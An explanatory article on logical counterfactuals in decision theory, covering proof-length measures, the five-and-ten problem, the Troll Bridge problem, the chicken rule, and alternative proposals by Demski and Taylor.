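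Eisenstat objected that if PA doesn't settle whether it is consistent, it shouldn't settle what would happen if A took action 1. Yet PA proves that if A takes action 1, PA is inconsistent. This connection comes from A's code and appears nowhere in U. It disappears if one replaces A with a program that simply takes action 1.

### LaVictoire's revised measure

LaVictoire revived the conjecture after talking with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later workshop. For a given set of axioms, let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ, or infinity if there is none. LaVictoire then defined

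ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ))

and read ν(φ) as something like the probability that φ would hold if the axioms did. If the shortest proof of φ has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 900, ν(φ) is 0.9.

LaVictoire's proposal differs from Garrabrant's in its axioms. It takes PA+N for some large N and adds A = a, the assumption that the agent takes action a. If the agent does not take that action, the result is usually inconsistent, since PA+N can prove which action the agent really takes. Every statement then has a proof, but some proofs are much longer than others. The revised conjecture was that, for modal agents in modal universes, the correct counterfactuals are those with high ν.

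In Eisenstat's example, the axioms are PA, the consistency of PA, and A = 1. To prove U = 10, one only needs to read the text of U and apply the two added axioms. To prove U = 0, one has to use Gödel's theorem to show that A takes action 2 if PA is consistent, and then use the contradiction with A = 1. So ν(U = 10) should be close to 1, which matches intuition, although LaVictoire acknowledged that there might be a much shorter proof of U = 0.

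LaVictoire wrote that the same reasoning handles Fallenstein's problem. The proof that action 1 yields 10 takes a little more work there, because it must first show that if PA is consistent, it does not prove that the agent avoids action 1. The proof of 0 still needs the longer argument by Löb's theorem.

The measure also agrees with some intuitions about impossible mathematics. If the shortest contradiction is k symbols long, ν always lies between 1/(k+2) and (k+1)/(k+2), so it can be near 0 or 1 only when k is large. Similarly, a mathematician can reason fairly confidently about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the theorem's proof is very long, but can say little about what would follow if 1 + 1 = 3. LaVictoire noted that naive set theory is an exception, since mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently in it before Russell found his paradox, although its axioms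 quickly lead to a contradiction.

*Counterfactual Induction*, a later attempt to build counterfactuals from proof lengths, adapts logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a market of simulated traders. It rates a statement by comparing the length of its shortest disproof with that of the shortest contradiction. These values do not behave entirely like probabilities. If exactly one of four events must happen, the scheme can give a value of about one half to each of the four statements of the form "one of these three will happen". Those values add up to about 2, but probabilities would add up to 3. A trader could profit from the difference, so the market prices cannot be ordinary probabilities.

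Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a version of LaVictoire's conjecture that adds the soundness of PA instead of its consistency. The counterexample uses a statement X about numbers that has nothing to do with the agent, where neither X nor ¬X has a proof shorter than some length L, even with the soundness of PA as an axiom. U returns 5 if A takes action b. If A takes action a, U returns 10 when X is true and 0 when X is false. A takes action a if PA has a proof shorter than L that A = a → U = 10, and otherwise takes b. A finds no such proof, since one would provide a short proof of X, so it takes b and gets 5.

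If we also assume A = a, then A's code implies that A = a → U = 10 has a short proof. PA is sound, so the implication is true and U = 10. This argument takes only a few lines, whatever X is. U = 0 should have no comparably short proof, because that would amount to a short proof of ¬X. So ν(U = 10) is close to 1 even if X is false and taking action a would really have given U = 0. As in the earlier counterexample, the argument infers from the agent's action that a search succeeded. LaVictoire accepted that the revised conjecture had failed. Eisenstat later remarked that there was "nothing deep" about the counterexample, because statements that are hard to evaluate are easy to produce.

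One commenter still considered LaVictoire's measure the best available candidate for objective counterfactuals, because some backward reasoning seems necessary. If an agent and a predictor run the same code, one can substitute a different action wherever that code appears in the universe and see what would happen. This doesn't work if the predictor runs a different program that depends on the same mathematical facts. To get from "the agent takes action a" to "the predictor expects a", one has to infer something about those facts from the agent's action and its decision rule.

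## Can an agent do without the chicken rule?

Demski presented a problem like Fallenstein's as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade through a stream. A safe crossing is worth 10, the stream 0 and the explosion −10. Demski credits all the results to Eisenstat and, less certainly, the story to Benson-Tilsen.

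In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. This is essentially Eisenstat's counterexample with new payoffs, and a proof-based agent can prove by a similar Löbian argument that crossing yields −10. Demski doesn't fault the decision to stay off the bridge, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But it is odd that the agent is certain of the explosion when it should be unsure. One might expect an agent that weighs probabilities to do better.

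### An agent that could take the risk

Demski's second agent has a probability for every statement and gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. It follows three rules, in this order:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(not cross) = 0, do not cross.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay off the bridge if there is a tie.

The first two rules are a probabilistic chicken rule. The agent needs them because the expected utility of crossing is an average over the cases where it crosses, and this average is undefined if those cases have probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the first rule makes the agent cross. If the agent gives a positive probability to everything it cannot refute, this is the same condition as in Fallenstein's problem, where the bad outcome occurs if the agent takes an action that PA proves it does not take.

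The agent can now reason as follows.

1. Suppose my logic proves "if I cross, I get −10".
2. Suppose also that I cross. The second rule never leads to crossing, so I crossed because of the first rule or the third.
3. The third rule applies only if P(cross) is above 0. By step 1, I give probability 0 to crossing and getting anything but −10, so the expected utility of crossing is −10. Staying off the bridge yields 0, so the third rule would have kept me off.
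4. I therefore crossed because of the first rule. The troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if "if I cross, I get −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays off the bridge. The size of the loss makes no difference. If the explosion yielded only −0.000001, an agent that weighed the outcomes would cross if it saw more than about a one in ten million chance of gaining the 10. This agent never weighs them, because the proof leaves it no uncertainty. Yet if it had crossed as a calculated risk, under the third rule, the troll would not have blown up the bridge.

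Demski compares this to Smoking Lesion, a standard problem in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by what it would expect on learning that it had taken it, so it doesn't smoke. An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) smokes, because it considers only what the action would cause. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency plays the role of the lesion, since it would cause both the agent to cross the bridge and the troll to blow it up. A proof-based agent adds "I cross" to what it knows and works out what follows, so it treats its own action as an observation, as an EDT agent does.

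### From playing chicken to exploring at random

It seems that the agent could simply try the bridge and see that it holds. Designers of learning agents often force them to experiment in this way, by making them act at random from time to time. Demski argues that such exploration is closely related to the chicken rule, and connects the two through a series of small changes:

- Take an action if you prove that you will not take it.
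- Take an action if you give it probability 0.
- Take an action if you give it a probability below some small number ε.
- Take an action at random with probability ε.

The first two rules coincide if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly the statements it can refute. The third extends the second to actions the agent has rarely taken, because it has little evidence about their results. The last replaces the agent's own uncertainty with an outside source of randomness. Exploration ensures that the agent has actually taken each action, whereas the chicken rule ensures only that each action occurs in some model of the agent's beliefs.

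If exploring counts as a dumb reason to cross, the troll can punish it too. Suppose the agent plays repeatedly, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. If the agent proved that crossing yields −10 in some round and crossed anyway, it must have been exploring or its logic must have been inconsistent, since expected utility would not have led it to cross. Either way the bridge blows up, so Löb's theorem applies again.

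Demski also states, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on logical induction eventually fails. It may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 in each round. Once it finds the Löbian proof, it never deliberately crosses again.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards without proving anything, can also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration. But if it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski gives two tests for a real Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and there must still be a sense in which it could have crossed safely. A troll that also punished any crossing not backed by a record of safe crossings would stop every learning agent, but that problem fails the second test, because no agent could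 build such a record.

*Troll Bridge* describes the result as a catch-22. Agents without the chicken rule are open to spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than problems like Troll Bridge. Adding the rule exposes them to a different Löbian proof, which uses the rule itself as the bad reason for acting. Modal UDT has the same problem, since its search order serves the same purpose as the rule.

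### Is the agent making a mistake?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane when put into words. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so the bridge would blow up. Demski agreed that this wasn't obviously crazy, but answered with an example from chess, in which a player could force checkmate in four moves by first moving the queen into danger. The player rejects this winning move, reasoning that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate.

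After a long exchange, Demski conceded part of the point, agreeing that it makes sense to expect more mistakes after a move that looks foolish for independent reasons. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks foolish because the player expects mistakes to follow it. Demski allowed that the proof-based agent might have such an independent reason, since it can never know that crossing is safe and would cross only if something had gone wrong. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk, and only the circular proof makes crossing look foolish.

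For the proof-based agent, Demski thinks the verdict depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think it controls the consistency of PA. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept that the agent has this control. One commenter argued that if you reason in PA, and PA might be inconsistent, you can't rule out seeing a ball both stop and keep rolling, so in that sense even a ball controls whether PA is consistent. Demski replied that PA proves no ball does both, so an agent that uses PA is sure the world is consistent and unsure only about PA. He objected that the agent expects the explosion only because it expects it, and that this reasoning leads to poor results, though he did not find control over PA absurd in itself.

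Another commenter distinguished between the agent and an observer, and Demski agreed. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent should not use that inference to decide whether to cross.

The troll may also seem unfair, because it reacts to the agent's reasons. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call it unfair to punish an agent for the details of how it thinks, and they assume fairness in their theorems about agents that could modify themselves. But an agent that has a sound logic and crosses deliberately always gets the 10, so it would never receive the punishment that deters it.

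### Does the proof depend on the details?

A reader named Stuart pointed out that the purely logical argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no proof. Demski answered that nobody knows how to choose the right default in advance, and that the troll can adapt by blowing up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent falls back on its default. The agent then no longer seems to control PA, but it still rejects crossing for a circular reason. Demski had not checked this proof in detail. In the probabilistic version, the same change to the troll handles an agent that breaks ties by crossing.

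Stuart also found a gap in the purely logical proof as Demski wrote it. The proof applies Löb's theorem after assuming that the agent crosses, but the theorem is not valid under an arbitrary assumption. To close the gap, one can assume first that the bad result is provable and then that the agent crosses, as in the probabilistic proof above, and apply Löb's theorem last, when no assumptions remain.

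Several commenters expected an agent with realistic uncertainty about logic to cross anyway. They argued that if a rule of thumb gives it 99% confidence that the bridge is safe, it has a good reason to cross without a proof. Demski replied that such an agent still accepts the proofs it finds, so once it finds the Löbian argument, its confidence in the bad outcome goes to 100%. The agent doesn't have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, as long as it eventually finds this proof.

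One of them then asked what "provable" means in that argument. If it means provable in PA, the agent may cross because it has not found the proof yet. If it means provable within the agent's limited search, the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski pointed to Andrew Critch's bounded version of the theorem, which covers proofs of limited length, but said it needs extra assumptions because a limited search might miss the relevant proof.

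*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) weakens Critch's assumption that a formal system can verify a proof of a given length by another proof whose length grows only in proportion. A polynomial bound is enough. But Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists as an open problem how long the resulting Löbian proof can be relative to the proof of the theorem's premise. So the argument can work for limited agents, but there is no general formula for how much computation an agent needs before it stops crossing.

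Another suggestion was that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the proof, or return to its earlier beliefs afterwards. Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop while its beliefs were still unreliable. Returning to earlier beliefs can also backfire. Suppose a powerful being rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises that it is doing so. If the agent realises this and then makes itself forget, it no longer knows which action to take, and it still gets punished.

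### Replacing the counterfactuals

The five-and-ten problem alone is fairly easy to avoid. A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes it to one mistake, using a logical "if" where the agent needs a counterfactual one. The LessWrong post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* corrects this by having the agent ask what the universe would return for a copy of itself hard-coded to take 10 in this situation, rather than what follows if it takes 10. The answer is 10, and because its own search plays no part in the proof, the agent needs no chicken rule.

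The post doesn't discuss Troll Bridge, but one can work out what happens there. A program hard-coded to cross never uses P(cross), so the probabilistic troll has no reason to punish it, and the agent crosses. In the purely logical version, the agent can't prove whether the hard-coded program gets 10 or −10, because that depends on whether PA is consistent. Demski thought this uncertainty was appropriate.

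A commenter, however, calls the method "basically CDT" and doubts that it can handle the problems for which researchers developed proof-based UDT. According to the post itself, such an agent defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that reads its code and cooperates only if doing so makes the agent cooperate. The agent defects because it considers only hard-coded versions of itself, and the other program would not cooperate with any of them.

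In 2020, Jessica Taylor proposed two ways to avoid logical counterfactuals. The first, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Before it acts, the agent is unsure what it will do and can compare its options with ordinary "if … then" statements. This is close to proof-based decision theory and has the same difficulties. Spurious proofs arise in the five-and-ten problem, so the agent probably needs the chicken rule, and Taylor accepted that Troll Bridge is then a problem.

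In Taylor's second proposal, an agent that had acted differently would have had different source code. An agent that proves "my code takes 5" can still consider what would happen if it took 10, because it would then have been running different code. The spurious proof therefore does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, and Taylor considers the chicken rule unnecessary. The result in Troll Bridge depends on which other code the agent imagines. If it imagines its own code with a special exception added, a troll could treat that exception as a dumb reason to cross.

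Demski doubted that such imagined worlds would be a good guide to action. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. A world in which its code makes it go right despite this experience may be a very strange one, where going right yields 100. The agent might then go right in the real world. Taylor replied that it is stranger still to imagine a program that maximises utility but takes the inferior action.

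*Counterfactual Induction* keeps logical counterfactuals but rates them by proof length. One reason it gives is that conditional probabilities are unreliable when the condition is very unlikely, because traders in the simulated market can then manipulate them cheaply. The measure favours the sensible answer in the five-and-ten problem, where the spurious proof is longer. It does worse on Troll Bridge. PA does not refute "the agent crosses", but it proves that a crossing agent doesn't get 10. The measure assigns 0 to any statement that can be disproved from a consistent assumption, so the safe crossing gets no weight.

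### Counterfactuals that need not follow proofs

Demski's own proposal, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, is to treat counterfactuals the way probability theory treats beliefs. The laws of probability constrain how a person's beliefs must fit together, but don't determine what anyone should believe about the weather. Demski suggests looking for the few similar constraints that rational counterfactuals must satisfy. In the most permissive version, the one basic rule is that if you believe A would happen if B did, and B does happen, then A must happen too. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking the action.

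This version has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. The agent experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. Demski prefers this because an agent that must try everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can learn what each action pays by trying it. In Troll Bridge, the Löbian argument fails at the step from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "the agent does not expect crossing to be good". The agent's counterfactual expectation doesn't have to follow the proof, so the agent might cross because it expects 10 from crossing.

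Demski nevertheless rejects the permissive version. If an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and that are certain to lose it money. The permissive version also learns poorly. For example, suppose that in Newcomb's problem the small box holds $1, and the large one holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the large box. An agent that does so and gets $10 may conclude that it would have got $11 by taking both. It may never correct this belief, because it never observes the result of the action it did not take.

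Demski therefore wants the two kinds of expectation to agree in every real situation but allows them to differ inside a hypothetical argument. Suppose the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying off. The Löbian argument begins with the supposition that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation then falls, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10. The agent would then cross for a good reason, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The argument fails, so the agent never finds the proof, and its two expectations never actually differ.

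A troll could punish any agent whose expectations differed in this way. Demski replies that such a troll would punish everyone who doesn't follow EDT, and since an agent that follows EDT doesn't cross, nobody could cross safely. It is harder to explain why the counterfactual expectation should be 10. An agent that held this belief whatever happened would pass the test without having learned anything about bridges.

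One way to keep the two expectations together is to learn counterfactuals from conditional bets, which refund the stake if the agent doesn't take the action. Demski expects this version to need the chicken rule again, because bets on an action that the agent certainly won't take would always be refunded. But the rule may do less harm here. An agent that crosses might have done so because the bets favoured crossing, so the Löbian argument no longer shows that the chicken rule was responsible. Ordinary conditional bets would not be enough, since their prices follow proofs in the way the argument requires. Demski had not constructed bets that avoid this, and left open whether they could work in logical induction.

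The chicken rule was a way to guarantee that an agent does not already know which action it will take. Demski and colleagues assume this in their 2025 theorems, so they do not need such a construction.
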